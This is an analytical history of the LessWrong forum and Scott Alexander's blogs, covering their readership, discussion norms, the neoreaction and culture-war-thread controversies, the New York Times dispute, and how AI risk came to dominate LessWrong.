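Between April 2012 and October 2016, the forum's page views fell by 71%, but visits fell by only 49%. The most likely explanation is that regular users, who check for new posts and follow arguments in the comments, left faster than people who found old articles through search engines. More than 80% of visitors who landed on "How to Be Happy" left without opening a second page. Visit counts therefore understate the forum's decline.

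Yudkowsky could still draw people to LessWrong when he published something. In the first half of March 2015, as the last chapters of HPMOR came out, the site averaged about 25,900 page views a day, compared with 21,000 in January. He was posting the chapters elsewhere, so many of these visitors had presumably come to discuss them. MIRI published his Sequences as a book the same month, which may also have increased traffic. By April the average had fallen to 18,700.

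Some decline would probably have happened anyway, as people moved from forums to social media. On the Straight Dope, an unrelated message board, the user thread *Has board traffic gone down significantly?* gives an average of 3,339 posts a day in 2012 and 2,572 in 2015, a fall of 23%. LessWrong's page views fell by 42% between April 2012 and April 2015. Posts and page views measure different things, and one other forum is a poor control group, but LessWrong's decline seems to have been partly due to problems specific to the site.

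The LessWrong post *Meta The Decline of Discussion* showed with charts that the number of new posts had been falling since 2011. Users had many theories about why. One commenter complained that all their favourite writers had stopped writing there. Another pointed out that people who learn to succeed at things have less time to argue online. Several blamed the site's manners, saying that users kept telling authors their posts belonged somewhere less prominent, and that even a writer who got plenty of votes might get mostly complaints in the comments.

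Some causes were more mundane. MIRI hired Muehlhauser and Nate Soares, two of the most promising writers to emerge after Yudkowsky, and both then stopped posting regularly. One user ran a series of fake accounts to downvote people he disliked, and the moderators could not reverse the votes.

In his own explanation, a Reddit comment, Alexander gave Yudkowsky's absence much more weight. He recalled that Yudkowsky could write about decision theory, metaphysics and self-help and make them feel like parts of one philosophy. When other people wrote about the same subjects, readers wondered why they were on a bulletin board full of things that didn't interest them. Yudkowsky also knew how to be unusual without sounding like a crackpot, and most of those who followed him didn't. Alexander thought a vicious circle then began. Good writers found the site embarrassing and left for their own blogs, so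 beginners wrote a larger share of the posts, which made the site more embarrassing. He expected that attempts to revive the site would address this circle but not its original cause, and would fail.

This is persuasive about why nobody replaced Yudkowsky, but it doesn't fit the dates well, because the forum had flourished for years after the daily essays ended. Alexander also omitted his own departure, though he was the forum's most popular remaining essayist. Other users thought he had left partly because he wanted to write about politics, which LessWrong discouraged under a rule that Yudkowsky had inspired.

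### Where the readers went

The 2016 census was meant to reach people who had left the forum. According to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Two*, 84.6% of respondents had not commented on LessWrong that year. More than half had never registered an account, up 19 percentage points since 2014, and the share who had read all or almost all of the Sequences had fallen five points to 23%.

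Census respondents also reported which communities they were active in. Of the 1,950 who answered, 832 named SSC, 353 named LessWrong, and 350 named the rationalist corner of the blogging site Tumblr. A year after HPMOR ended, 230 still named a forum about the novel.

The gap was wider for reading. About 64% of respondents read SSC regularly, while 13% regularly read LessWrong. By then Yudkowsky was posting mainly on Facebook, where 325 respondents read him regularly. LessWrong, the forum he had founded, had 239 regular readers among the respondents, and Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias had 206.

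A link from Alexander may have inflated SSC's lead, but it would not explain why more people regularly read Yudkowsky's Facebook page than LessWrong. Facebook has no good archive for essays and no way for a stranger to find the best posts, so the people who read Yudkowsky there probably came for him.

When asked whether they would consider rejoining LessWrong, 557 people said yes, 205 said yes on certain conditions and 216 said no. Another 668 said they had never left, nearly twice as many as were active on the site. The organiser guessed that they meant the community rather than the forum, which would mean that many people felt they belonged to LessWrong without using it.

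Their wishes for a successor had little to do with either writer. About 78% wanted more testing of ideas against data, and 71% wanted more attention to outside sources. Only 13% wanted more about AI, while 31% wanted less. Slightly more people wanted less politics than wanted more. Those who set conditions for coming back mostly asked for something worth reading.

The organiser concluded that Alexander was the person most likely to reunite everyone, perhaps by inviting guest posts on SSC, but that he was too busy to do it without a team. This was the organiser's judgement, not a survey result. It was reasonable given where the readers were, but Alexander never tried to bring everyone back together.

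The traffic and census data are fairly good evidence that readers followed Alexander. After he left, the forum shrank, and a large share of its former readers were reading him at his new site. The evidence that they followed Yudkowsky is weaker. A loyal minority followed him to Facebook, but most respondents did not read him there regularly, and the forum grew fastest after his most productive period.

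### The rebuilt forum

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, made the first serious attempt to revive LessWrong in late November 2016, when she urged rationalists to make it their common meeting place again. She argued that people can build on one another's thinking only if they can all be expected to have read the same set of posts. Page views rose from about 11,000 a day in the middle of the month to about 14,000 in the week of her appeal. Some old contributors returned for a week or two, but about a month later users were discussing whether to try harder or try something else.

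Habryka's team took over in 2017 and started with $90,000 in donations, $80,000 of it from the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* lists Habryka and Ben Pace as working on the site full-time, with part-time help from Matthew Graves of MIRI. The old site ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code from 2008, which few programmers could work on without weeks of study. Habryka said that on the new site he could add a feature in an afternoon that would previously have taken weeks of negotiation and a hired contractor.

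The team also planned to have authors post to their own pages, from which moderators and users with high karma would promote the best work to the front page. Habryka thought beginners needed to write naive essays to learn, and this system would let them keep doing so without everyone else having to read them.

The change in leadership may have mattered as much as the software. Yudkowsky had left, but users still believed that he owned the site and could veto changes, and nobody else had clear authority to make them. With the agreement of the people involved, Graves became "benevolent dictator for life", a programmers' joke title for the person who has the last word on a project. Habryka blamed the whole decline on nobody having the motivation, mandate and resources to prevent it. In his view, a forum decays unless somebody looks after it. If he is right, Yudkowsky's departure was damaging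 mainly because it left nobody in charge.

The relaunch is not a good test of that view, because the team used both writers. LessWrong reposted some of Alexander's essays, and the team asked Yudkowsky for *Inadequate Equilibria*, his short book on when an individual can expect to know better than established institutions, to help attract people to the new site. According to *Data Analysis of LW*, by a member of the site's team, the book appeared on 28 October 2017, about five weeks after the open beta began. Activity began to rise at about that time, but the two events were so close together that monthly graphs can't separate the effect of the book from that of the new site.

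The later activity is more informative, because a single book should produce a burst that fades. The same analysis found that activity held up for more than a year. The number of people posting each month returned to about three-quarters of its historical level, and more new users were voting and reading while logged in than at any time in the old site's history. The median post also grew from 500 words to about 1,000. *A Brief History of LessWrong* also reports that activity recovered and then stayed steady.

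The new readers were less attached to the site, however. Until 2014, the median logged-in user visited the old site on four or five days a month, compared with two or three on the new one. A rough count suggested that about 5% of newcomers were still returning after three months, down from about 20% in the past, though the analyst had little confidence in these figures. The site held steady because new arrivals replaced those who left.

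Comments on LessWrong never returned to their old level. In the discussion of *History of LessWrong*, a set of activity graphs from 2018, one user said he missed getting hundreds of comments a day, which he had written his own software to keep up with. One of the people running the site conceded that the relaunch had done relatively little for comments, and noted that Alexander's posts still drew enormous numbers of them on his own blog, SSC. Readers could argue about his posts there without going back to LessWrong.

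Alexander was therefore too pessimistic about a revival, at least in posts and readers. The site recovered without Yudkowsky posting nearly as often as he once had, and paid staff best explain why the recovery lasted. This is evidence against the idea that LessWrong's users would gather only around its founder. Yudkowsky still mattered to the revival, because Habryka wanted to preserve a body of writing that everyone could be expected to know, and most of that writing was still the Sequences.

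### The deletion of Slate Star Codex

Alexander's silence in 2020 is a better test than either of these, because it began overnight and had nothing to do with how the blog was doing. On 22 June he took down all of SSC and left a single post explaining why. Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, was writing about the blog and, Alexander said, had told him that the article would include his full name. Alexander expected a mostly favourable piece, partly about how early the blog had taken the coronavirus seriously.

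Alexander gave two reasons for wanting to keep his surname out of the newspaper's story. Psychiatrists try to keep their private lives from patients, and he feared for his patients and his job if patients could find the blog by searching for him. He had also received death threats, and he shared a house with ten other people, including small children. He reasoned that there would be no story without a blog. He asked readers to complain to the newspaper politely.

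More than six thousand people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, signed a petition within days. The number of signatures doesn't measure devotion to Alexander very well, because signing took a minute and many people who seldom read him objected to newspapers exposing pseudonymous writers.

A Times spokeswoman declined to discuss an unpublished article, but said that when the paper reported on influential people, it aimed to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it could. Alexander said the reporter had told him that using real names was the paper's policy. A writer in National Review objected that the Times had applied this policy inconsistently. Jasper Jackson wrote in the New Statesman that he could not see why the name was important enough to justify the harm that publishing it might do, but he warned that everyone was relying on Alexander's account of what the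 reporter had said.

Alexander's supporters also drew criticism from Gideon Lewis-Kraus in The New Yorker that July. He pointed out that Alexander's surname had never been hard to find, and he thought that people who pride themselves on interpreting others charitably had been quick to assume the worst about an article nobody had read. He also suggested that Alexander might have been worried about what else a reporter would find in the archive.

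By September Alexander had decided that he would not be able to stay anonymous, and that trying to protect his name had drawn more attention to it. He arranged to leave his employer and later opened his own practice. In January 2021 he published his full name himself, in the first post on Astral Codex Ten.

The Times article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared on 13 February. It presented SSC as a window into the thinking of the technology industry, and as a place where people, including white supremacists and neo-fascists, could discuss almost anything. It also said that Alexander had aligned himself in a post with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, who had proposed a link between race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had been agreeing with Murray about poverty, and that the article implied he had meant race.

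Alexander had the stronger argument about that passage, because the post in question was about helping the poor, but the article's defenders had a reasonable case on the larger question. Elizabeth Spiers, a journalist and former newspaper editor, argued that his admirers misunderstood what reporters do and had expected a flattering profile. A blog that powerful people read is a fair subject for an unfriendly article, and some of SSC's commenters did hold the views the Times described. By then Alexander's full name was already public, so the original dispute was moot.

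For seven months, SSC's readers had no new essays, only an occasional update. Some kept talking on the subreddit and the Discord server, and a group of commenters set up a bulletin board called Data Secrets Lox, an anagram of "Slate Star Codex". Their conversations evidently did not depend entirely on Alexander's posts.

Alexander's readers followed him when he returned. He kept his old habits, but the new blog had a different address, publisher and name, which is an anagram of "Scott Alexander". By his own account, Substack guaranteed him $250,000 for the first year. The company normally keeps a tenth of what subscribers pay, so it evidently expected his audience to follow him. That summer, volunteers around the world offered to hold meetups for his readers.

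ACX's count of 125,000 subscribers doesn't show how many SSC readers followed Alexander, because it dates from more than five years after the move and doesn't separate old readers from new ones. The reader surveys allow a rougher comparison, and ACX's recent ones drew at least a quarter fewer responses than SSC's last three. Response rates may have differed, though, and even if they didn't, the respondents were not necessarily the same people. The dispute with the Times also gave Alexander a great deal of publicity, which may have drawn some of ACX's audience.

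Even so, this is the strongest evidence that readers followed a person rather than a venue. LessWrong's readers had drifted to SSC over several years while the forum was getting worse, so they had other reasons to leave. SSC was thriving when Alexander shut it down, and its readers had somewhere else to talk, yet a large audience gathered again around his new posts.

The quality of the comments may not have held up as well as the readership. *Your Review*, a reader's essay on ACX about its commenters, compares the comments on both blogs and finds a clear drop in several markers of quality. This surprised the essay's author, who had enjoyed commenting on both and noticed no decline. Alexander had looked into whether his own writing had got worse and found little evidence of it.

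## The rules of argument they wrote and where those rules were strained

The quality of a comment section depends partly on what its members expect of one another. A discussion norm is a rule about how people should argue, which a group enforces with praise, criticism, votes or bans. A monarchist and a democrat can follow the same norms despite their different beliefs, and a shared belief in democracy doesn't guarantee that two people will argue by the same rules.

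The difference is clearest when people criticise an argument whose conclusion they accept. In early 2014 Alexander attacked an article that used false statistics about rape. An activist complained that he debated evil people calmly but got angry at people he largely agreed with. Alexander agreed that he did this. He objected to the article's dishonesty, whatever he thought of its cause.

### Yudkowsky on politics, evidence and moderation

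Yudkowsky's best-known norm comes from *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, an early 2007 essay that advises writers to avoid examples from current politics when their point is about something else. He argues that humans evolved in conditions where losing a political argument could get someone killed, and that people therefore treat arguments as soldiers, defending all those on their own side and attacking all those on the other, even if they weigh evidence fairly at work. He offers no data for the evolutionary claim, but his advice doesn't depend on it.

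Yudkowsky's example is a standard puzzle in AI research. All Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so is Nixon a pacifist? The puzzle is about reasoning from conflicting generalisations, and any two groups would have worked. A Republican student might conclude mainly that people in the field dislike Republicans. When he wrote about disputed categories, Yudkowsky followed his own advice by using bleggs and rubes rather than a category people were fighting over.

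Yudkowsky's essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" is narrower than the rule it became. He wrote that he was not asking people to be apolitical, and that they should go ahead and discuss a political subject but not blame an entire party. LessWrong users came to treat the title as a reason to avoid politics altogether. Some objected, in posts such as "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer" (2012), but users have cited the essay from March 2007 to May 2026, which is good evidence that the norm took hold. Alexander wrote the most popular post that cites it, in 2012.

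A second norm is to say, before looking at the evidence, what would change your mind. It follows from conservation of expected evidence, because a result can support a belief only if a different result would have weakened it. In "Is That Your True Rejection?" Yudkowsky describes people who dismiss his views on AI because he has no doctorate. He suspects that if he had one they would find another reason, so debating his qualifications would waste everyone's time.

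The third norm is about moderation. In "Well-Kept Gardens Die by Pacifism" (2009), Yudkowsky describes how a forum decays. A fool joins an intelligent discussion, and capable members feel obliged to correct him. The members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave first, which lowers the quality further and gives others a reason to go. Yudkowsky thinks moderators usually act too late because they are afraid of seeming like censors. He argues that academics find it easy to condemn censorship because high fees and the power of grading already keep troublemakers out of their classrooms, whereas anyone can join an online forum. He told LessWrong's users to downvote comments that seemed poor without waiting to be certain, and he predicted that they would be right at least nine times in ten.

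LessWrong's later history only partly supports Yudkowsky. By Alexander's account, good writers did leave early and make the decline worse. But one user also used fake accounts to downvote people he disliked. *Discourse Norms*, a LessWrong post on moderators and bullying, describes how established members can be rude to a newcomer with unusual ideas while the moderators, who are their friends, do nothing. The post advises moderators to step in on the newcomer's side, or the forum will end up serving one group of friends. Yudkowsky had thought that people who disliked a moderator could simply leave, and that a forum with truly abusive moderators was probably not worth saving. That is easier to accept from someone who, by his own account, had often run the server. In 2010 he used his power as a moderator to ban discussion of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment.

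### Alexander on charity, honesty and confidence

Alexander's main norm is charity, which means reading an opponent's claim in its most reasonable sense before answering it. Rationalists call a more demanding version "steelmanning", the opposite of attacking a straw man. It means building the strongest form of an opponent's argument, even if opponents have never put it that way. In 2013 Alexander did this for a political movement he rejected, in a long summary called "Reactionary Philosophy In An Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell".

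Alexander's *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014) defends charity and honesty at length. It replies to an activist who had argued that politics is war and that a side with a just cause should use every weapon that works, including lies. On the activist's view, giving up a weapon does not stop enemies from using it.

Alexander replies by imagining a country where radical Catholics and Protestants kill each other. Both sides do badly, so they agree to stop. Each then tries to ban the other's worship whenever it controls the government, and again both are better off agreeing not to. He thinks a truce on malicious lies would be a third such agreement. The obvious objection is that governments can enforce the first two agreements but not the third.

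His first answer is that people inherit some truces that nobody designed or polices, which he jokingly calls "divine grace". When he lived in Ireland, a friend who opposed abortion thought he was responsible for killing millions of babies, yet she invited him to dinner and did not poison the food. His second answer is that honest people can seek one another out and exclude those who cheat. If their company is pleasant enough, outsiders will accept the rules in order to join.

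A small model shows when exclusion is enough. Suppose that each debate is worth 3 points to someone who argues honestly among honest people, and 5 to someone who gets away with a lie. The group then expels the liar, who has to argue elsewhere for 1 point a time. If w is the probability that each debate leads to another, the expected totals are:

honest: 3 / (1 − w)

lie, then expulsion: 5 + w / (1 − w)

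Honesty is the better strategy if w is greater than 1/2. The truce can therefore hold on a forum where the same people meet every week, but it is much weaker among strangers who may never meet again. Alexander concedes something similar when he says a community needs some norms before this kind of niceness can work.

He also argues that charity limits the damage when he is wrong. When he was younger, he thought being transgender was "really, really dumb". Because he believed in leaving people alone, he didn't bother transgender people and got angry at those who did. He later decided he had been badly mistaken. Someone who believed in attacking bad people with every available weapon would have done much more harm with the same mistake.

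Not all rationalists accepted the conclusion. *LINK*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, drew 137 comments. The user who started it thought politeness obviously becomes silly at some point and asked how dire the consequences would have to be before debating dishonestly was worthwhile.

Alexander uses "epistemic status" notes to follow another norm, which is to tell readers how confident you are. In a note at the top of a post, a writer might call the argument speculative, or say that they are sure of the facts but not of the explanation. The note helps readers only if it affects how they use the post. A writer can also use it to deflect criticism, by calling a claim speculative while still benefiting from its influence.

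### Where the two differ

Yudkowsky and Alexander both think that a good forum has to keep some people out. Alexander also describes a walled garden, from which people who want honest discussion have already excluded creationists and Nazis. But Yudkowsky tells users to act on their own judgement of quality as soon as they form it. Alexander looks mainly at whether people argue honestly, and he is wary of individuals who punish others on their own initiative. In *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* (2016), he accepts that harsh measures such as refusing a licence to someone who has driven drunk ten times, or arresting a rancher who won't pay taxes, are sometimes right, but he wants people to agree on them first.

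Yudkowsky wanted to keep politics out of essays on other subjects, while Alexander made political quarrels the subject of some of his best-known essays and relied on charity to keep the discussion civil. But if a forum judges people by how they argue, it can admit people with terrible ideas as long as they are polite and well read.

### Neoreaction

Neoreactionaries oppose democracy and want to return to older forms of government, such as monarchy. Their best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Some neoreactionaries took part in discussions on LessWrong and Slate Star Codex.

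1. The best response to a bad idea is to state it fairly and refute it.
2. A forum can do this without lending the idea standing.

Alexander acted on both in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013). He worried that his earlier summary had steelmanned the movement too well by presenting strong arguments that its members didn't rely on. This time he argued against claims by the bloggers Moldbug and Michael Anissimov, including Anissimov's claim that modern society is in severe decline.

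Before looking at any figures, Alexander said that long-term, unmistakable trends across most Western countries would persuade him, but that a decline that had started in 2005 or was confined to Britain would not. He then went through Anissimov's examples. Victorian England had between one and two murders a year per 100,000 people, compared with 1.2 in modern Britain. Happiness had risen in 19 of the 26 countries with long-term data. American suicide rates had fallen by about 20% between 1960 and 2002.

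This is a good example of Yudkowsky's second norm, because the standard stops both sides from choosing convenient dates. Alexander was less careful when he explained away a rise in American suicides between 1999 and 2010. He suggested that the recession was probably to blame, but the recession began only at the end of 2007. He didn't need the explanation, since an eleven-year rise in one country did not meet his own standard.

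Neoreactionaries were not persuaded, and they held Alexander to his own norm of charity. The blog Isegoria, in a post also called *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), quotes the blogger Foseti, who thought that Alexander's first summary had described most reactionaries faithfully and that the rebuttal had not. Foseti said he had never read a reactionary who argued that everything was getting worse. Anissimov had come close to arguing that, but he was only one reactionary. In March 2014 Alexander added a note saying that he no longer endorsed everything in the FAQ, that the part on decline was weaker than it should be, and that the complaint about treating all reactionaries like Anissimov seemed reasonable.

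The episode partly supports the first premise. Anissimov corrected one misleading graph of government debt after Alexander pointed it out, and readers could check the rest. The second premise is harder to defend. The FAQ calls Moldbug "an exceptionally far-thinking and knowledgeable writer". This courtesy may keep a neoreactionary reading, but readers who have never heard of Moldbug also learn that a writer they trust respects him.

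The same problem appeared on LessWrong in *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?*, a 2014 thread with 621 comments. The user who started it had discovered neoreaction through LessWrong, and one commenter hadn't heard of it anywhere else. Another commenter noticed that posts beginning "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." seemed to outnumber posts by actual neoreactionaries. The same commenter thought the subject was "catnip" for people who enjoy unusual ideas, and promised to post about it no more than once a month.

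Commenters disagreed about whether to answer neoreactionaries at all. One wanted to dismiss them as people dismiss creationists. Another replied that critics had debated creationism thoroughly long before LessWrong existed, but somebody still had to refute a new movement. Votes also caused confusion. One user had upvoted a neoreactionary's explanation for its clarity without agreeing with it, and realised that outsiders might read the score as support.

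One commenter, whom another user identified as Alexander, described a vicious circle. Somebody associates LessWrong with neoreactionaries, though there are "like ten of them here total". People then come to LessWrong to discuss neoreaction, which strengthens the association and attracts more discussion. He suggested moving the discussion to an open thread on SSC, since his own reputation was already beyond saving. Alexander was trying to protect the forum, much as Yudkowsky had recommended, but he was also conceding that a forum can lend an idea standing merely by discussing it.

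Yudkowsky has strongly rejected neoreaction. When the news site TechCrunch linked the movement to LessWrong in 2013, he replied that the forum was explicitly in favour of the Enlightenment.

The 2016 census counted 28 neoreactionaries among 3,060 responses, or 0.92%, but that percentage is too low because many respondents skipped the question. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) breaks down charitable donations by political affiliation, and its groups add up to 1,515 people, of whom 28 would be 1.8%. There were 237 social democrats and 217 progressives, but only 38 conservatives. Neoreactionaries were therefore rare, but there were about three-quarters as many of them as conservatives.

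Neoreactionaries may also have been more visible from outside. A LessWrong user imagined a society of 10 neoreactionaries and 10,000 liberals, where 5 neoreactionaries and 500 liberals read the site. Neoreactionaries would be only about 1% of its readers, but half of all neoreactionaries would read it, so a journalist who interviewed them would keep hearing about LessWrong. Anyone who then called it a neoreactionary site would be making the same mistake as the doctors in Yudkowsky's mammography problem.

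### Whether open debate gave such ideas shelter

Gideon Lewis-Kraus argued in the New Yorker that the rationalists' commitment to open debate had sometimes sheltered objectionable ideas. He thought they could treat such debates as contests because most of them had never suffered discrimination, and that they often failed to take account of power and history. If someone proposes that a racial group is less intelligent, members of that group have more at stake than anyone else. Even if the discussion is polite, some of them may leave rather than argue, and the forum then loses people who are best placed to object.

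The EA Forum post *Slate Star Codex EA and self reflection* went further, arguing that even engaging with eugenics or white supremacy could lead to very bad outcomes, and that effective altruism should distance itself from communities that engaged with them. Many readers voted it down. One of them objected that it misrepresented both the dispute over Slate Star Codex and the community's response.

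*The Framers and the Framed*, a post on the blog The Scholar's Stage, listed eight writers besides Alexander who had taken his side after the 2021 New York Times article, and three who had taken the newspaper's. One of the eight, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, understood the article's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed in one sense, because some people who are taught to think for themselves will think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk.

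A contributor to the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy defended SSC's circle while opposing many of the views found there. She said many of the people in the Times article were in many ways her worst enemies, and she thought neoreactionary ideas, carried to their conclusion, lead to eugenics. But she said she would not treat her worst enemies' ideas the way the reporter had treated the ideas of the people around SSC.

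Aaronson's argument is reasonable, but it depends on how many people open debate leads into bad ideas and how many it leads out of them, and nobody has measured either number. The census does not help much, because its figure of 28 could come from a forum that talked hundreds of people out of neoreaction, or from one that introduced it to hundreds who then left for neoreactionary blogs.

### The culture war thread

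Alexander eventually decided that hosting open debate was too great a burden for him. A reader had set up a subreddit for discussing SSC, and arguments about race, gender and Donald Trump began to take it over. The moderators confined these subjects, which Americans call the culture war, to a single thread. They expected this to calm the arguments, but the thread grew to thousands of comments a week and attracted people who had never heard of the blog. Alexander was an honorary moderator who did little moderating and, he admitted, rarely read the thread.

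In *RIP Culture War Thread* (February 2019), Alexander defended the thread as a place where people with very different views had talked to one another and a few had changed their minds. His critics called it an echo chamber for the far right. According to his reader survey, 51% of its participants were left of centre and 49% right of centre. Only 14% were even somewhat favourable to Trump, 7% identified as alt-right and one person identified as a neo-Nazi.

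The survey shows that not everyone there was on the far right, but it counts people rather than comments, so a few prolific extremists could still have set the tone. Alexander also classified ten random comments and found four neutral, three left-wing and three conservative. That sample is so small that conservatives could plausibly have written anywhere from about 7% to 65% of the comments.

Alexander thought volunteer moderators could easily remove spam, slurs and abuse, but had a harder problem with people who argued civilly for appalling opinions. Someone could politely defend paedophilia at great length, for example, without breaking any fair rule. If such views make up 1% of a forum, he wrote, they will still make up 100% of what outsiders hear about it. In a thread with 4,000 comments, 1% is 40 comments, which is plenty for a hostile article. The walled garden of his 2014 essay had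 no defence against this, because it excluded people only for dishonesty and abuse.

By Alexander's account, the people who attacked him over the thread called him a Nazi, although he is Jewish and lost distant family in the Holocaust. Some posted his real name, others urged his friends to drop him, and one person phoned the clinic where he worked, pretended to be a patient and tried to get him fired. He had what he called a nervous breakdown. He attributed some of the hostility to his own bad opinions and bad judgement rather than to the thread. He also thought SSC could do more for causes such as AI and effective charity if it were not at the centre of a harassment campaign.

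Around October 2018 Alexander asked the moderators to move the thread somewhere with no connection to his blog. Those most involved in running it strongly opposed him, but nine people, moderators and others with a stake in it, voted 5 to 4 in his favour. He evidently had influence over the subreddit but could not give orders, even about a thread that people were using to attack him. Three of the moderators who had wanted to keep the thread continued the discussion on a new subreddit, r/TheMotte, where the top post had 4,243 comments after a week.

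Alexander still thought that the only way to deal with hard questions was to let everybody have their say. He advertised the new subreddit and kept SSC's own comments open, but he advised anyone planning to host a similar discussion to consider staying anonymous. He was also upset with friends in the rationalist community who had said they wished the subreddit's users couldn't speak, which suggests that some rationalists gave up on open debate when it threatened their reputation. He admitted that he also found his norms hard to keep. The harassment, he wrote, had made him bitter and quick to assume bad faith in people who disagreed with him, and he asked readers to follow what he had said a few years earlier rather than what he now did.

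## How AI became the movement's main subject

The vote over the culture war thread showed that Alexander could not dictate what his readers discussed, but a writer can set an agenda without that power. AI is the most important example, since it is now the largest topic on LessWrong and Yudkowsky was writing about it before the forum existed. It is also the hardest example to judge, because AI has advanced so quickly that any forum for people who like science and computers would probably be discussing it by now, whoever had founded it. Yudkowsky and Alexander deserve credit only if they led rationalists to take up the subject earlier than they otherwise would have, or to approach it differently.

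### Why Yudkowsky taught rationality first

In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky said his long-term goals had never changed. He wanted intelligent life that began with humans to survive, thrive and keep its values, and he thought self-improving AI was the best means. He had tried for a few years to get other people involved, without success, and had decided they lacked the basics needed to follow the advanced arguments.

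Yudkowsky thought AI research could never compete for donations with a charity for treating rare diseases in cute kittens unless donors understood three ideas. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to care roughly as much about a hundred victims as about a million. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging something by how it makes one feel. Marginal expected utility is the good that one more dollar or hour of work will do on average.

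Suppose a donation could either save one life for certain or reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk saves eight lives on average, so a donor who trusts this calculation will choose it. But if the donation reduces the risk by only one in a trillion, it saves 0.008 lives on average, and the certain option saves 125 times as many. Yudkowsky teaches people to do this calculation and act on the answer even if it feels wrong, but his lessons don't provide the probability, which nobody has measured.

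For that, readers needed Yudkowsky's arguments about AI itself. In the same interview, he pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so physics seems to allow a mind that works a million times faster than ours and does a year's thinking every 31 seconds. He also argued that such a mind would keep whatever goals it started with. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't currently want anyone to die. A machine that could rewrite itself would leave its goals unchanged for the same reason, so its designers would have to get them right in advance.

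Some readers did not see how the lessons in rationality led to the conclusion about AI. One early LessWrong user complained that the forum was mostly about rationality and that the case for worrying about AI consisted of arguments rather than evidence. Another had come to accept the case but could not identify which essay had been persuasive. Perhaps the Sequences had taught this reader to consider being wrong, or perhaps the reader had noticed that a very smart author believed the case. Yudkowsky was aiming for the first effect, but his essays could easily produce the second.

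### From a banned topic to a research forum

When Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, he banned users from discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, and the singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than people change the world beyond recognition. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, the ban lasted about two months, until the end of April 2009. Users called these subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named", after the villain in Harry Potter.

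The ban makes it hard to argue that the forum was only ever a way to recruit people for AI research. But Yudkowsky presumably thought that without it, his own interest in AI would dominate the forum. AI had already taken up much of Overcoming Bias in late 2008, when he and Hanson debated there whether an AI could improve itself very quickly.

The subject grew slowly after the ban ended. In 2018 the LessWrong team opened the AI Alignment Forum, for research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Habryka explained its purpose in a 2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. To understand the field in 2017, he wrote, a newcomer had to talk to a few core researchers or spend more than 200 hours piecing it together from public writing. By 2020, he wrote, many people could do so in 20 to 30 hours by reading the best posts. Every post on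 the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so LessWrong's ordinary readers kept seeing AI research.

Yudkowsky wrote little of this material. Habryka's appeal presents 14 posts about AI with testimonials from researchers, and only one is by Yudkowsky. The others include a series by two MIRI researchers, a post by the leading alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and another writer's guide to Christiano's own approach to the problem. Habryka chose the posts to impress donors, so they are not a random sample. Still, by the 2020s other people were writing most of the answers to a question Yudkowsky had put on the agenda.

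### The surge of 2022

Nobody seems to have published yearly figures for AI's share of LessWrong posts. The best data come from *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by the site's team. The site labels most posts with one of six main tags: AI, rationality, world modelling, world optimisation, community and practical advice. In 2021 none of these applied to more than 30% of posts. In April 2022 the number of AI posts jumped while most other topics held steady, and soon the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

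Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on April Fools' Day. In a tone that left readers unsure how much he was joking, he argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe. He proposed that people work to die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On this scale, raising humanity's chance from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, because each roughly doubles the odds. The measure gives people a reason to keep working even if they expect to fail. In June he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave more than forty reasons for pessimism. One was that researchers would have to make the first dangerously capable AI safe on their first attempt.

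Within a week of the April post, Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The LessWrong team thought that the essays and the new models had together convinced many readers that the danger was real. They also mentioned that programmes to train new alignment researchers had begun to produce results. The rival explanations for the movement's focus on AI therefore overlap, but the dates help to separate them.

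| Explanation | Relevant dates | Fit with the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essays | April and June 2022 | The April essay appeared just as the surge began |
| Progress in AI before ChatGPT | PaLM and DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Equally good, but other forums reacted later |
| Donors' money | Plentiful until FTX collapsed in November 2022 | Fits a gradual rise better than a sudden jump |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Too late for the surge, but fits the peak in 2023 |

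Money certainly contributed to the shift. A commenter on the LessWrong team's post observed that two large funders, Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had more money than they could find places to give it. Grants paid for researchers, who write posts, but researchers take months to train, so a jump in a single month is hard to explain by funding. If FTX's money had been the main cause, AI activity should also have fallen when the exchange went bankrupt. Instead, many of the site's measures of activity peaked in 2023. In his appeal, Habryka attributes this largely to ChatGPT, "AGI Ruin" and an article Yudkowsky wrote for Time.

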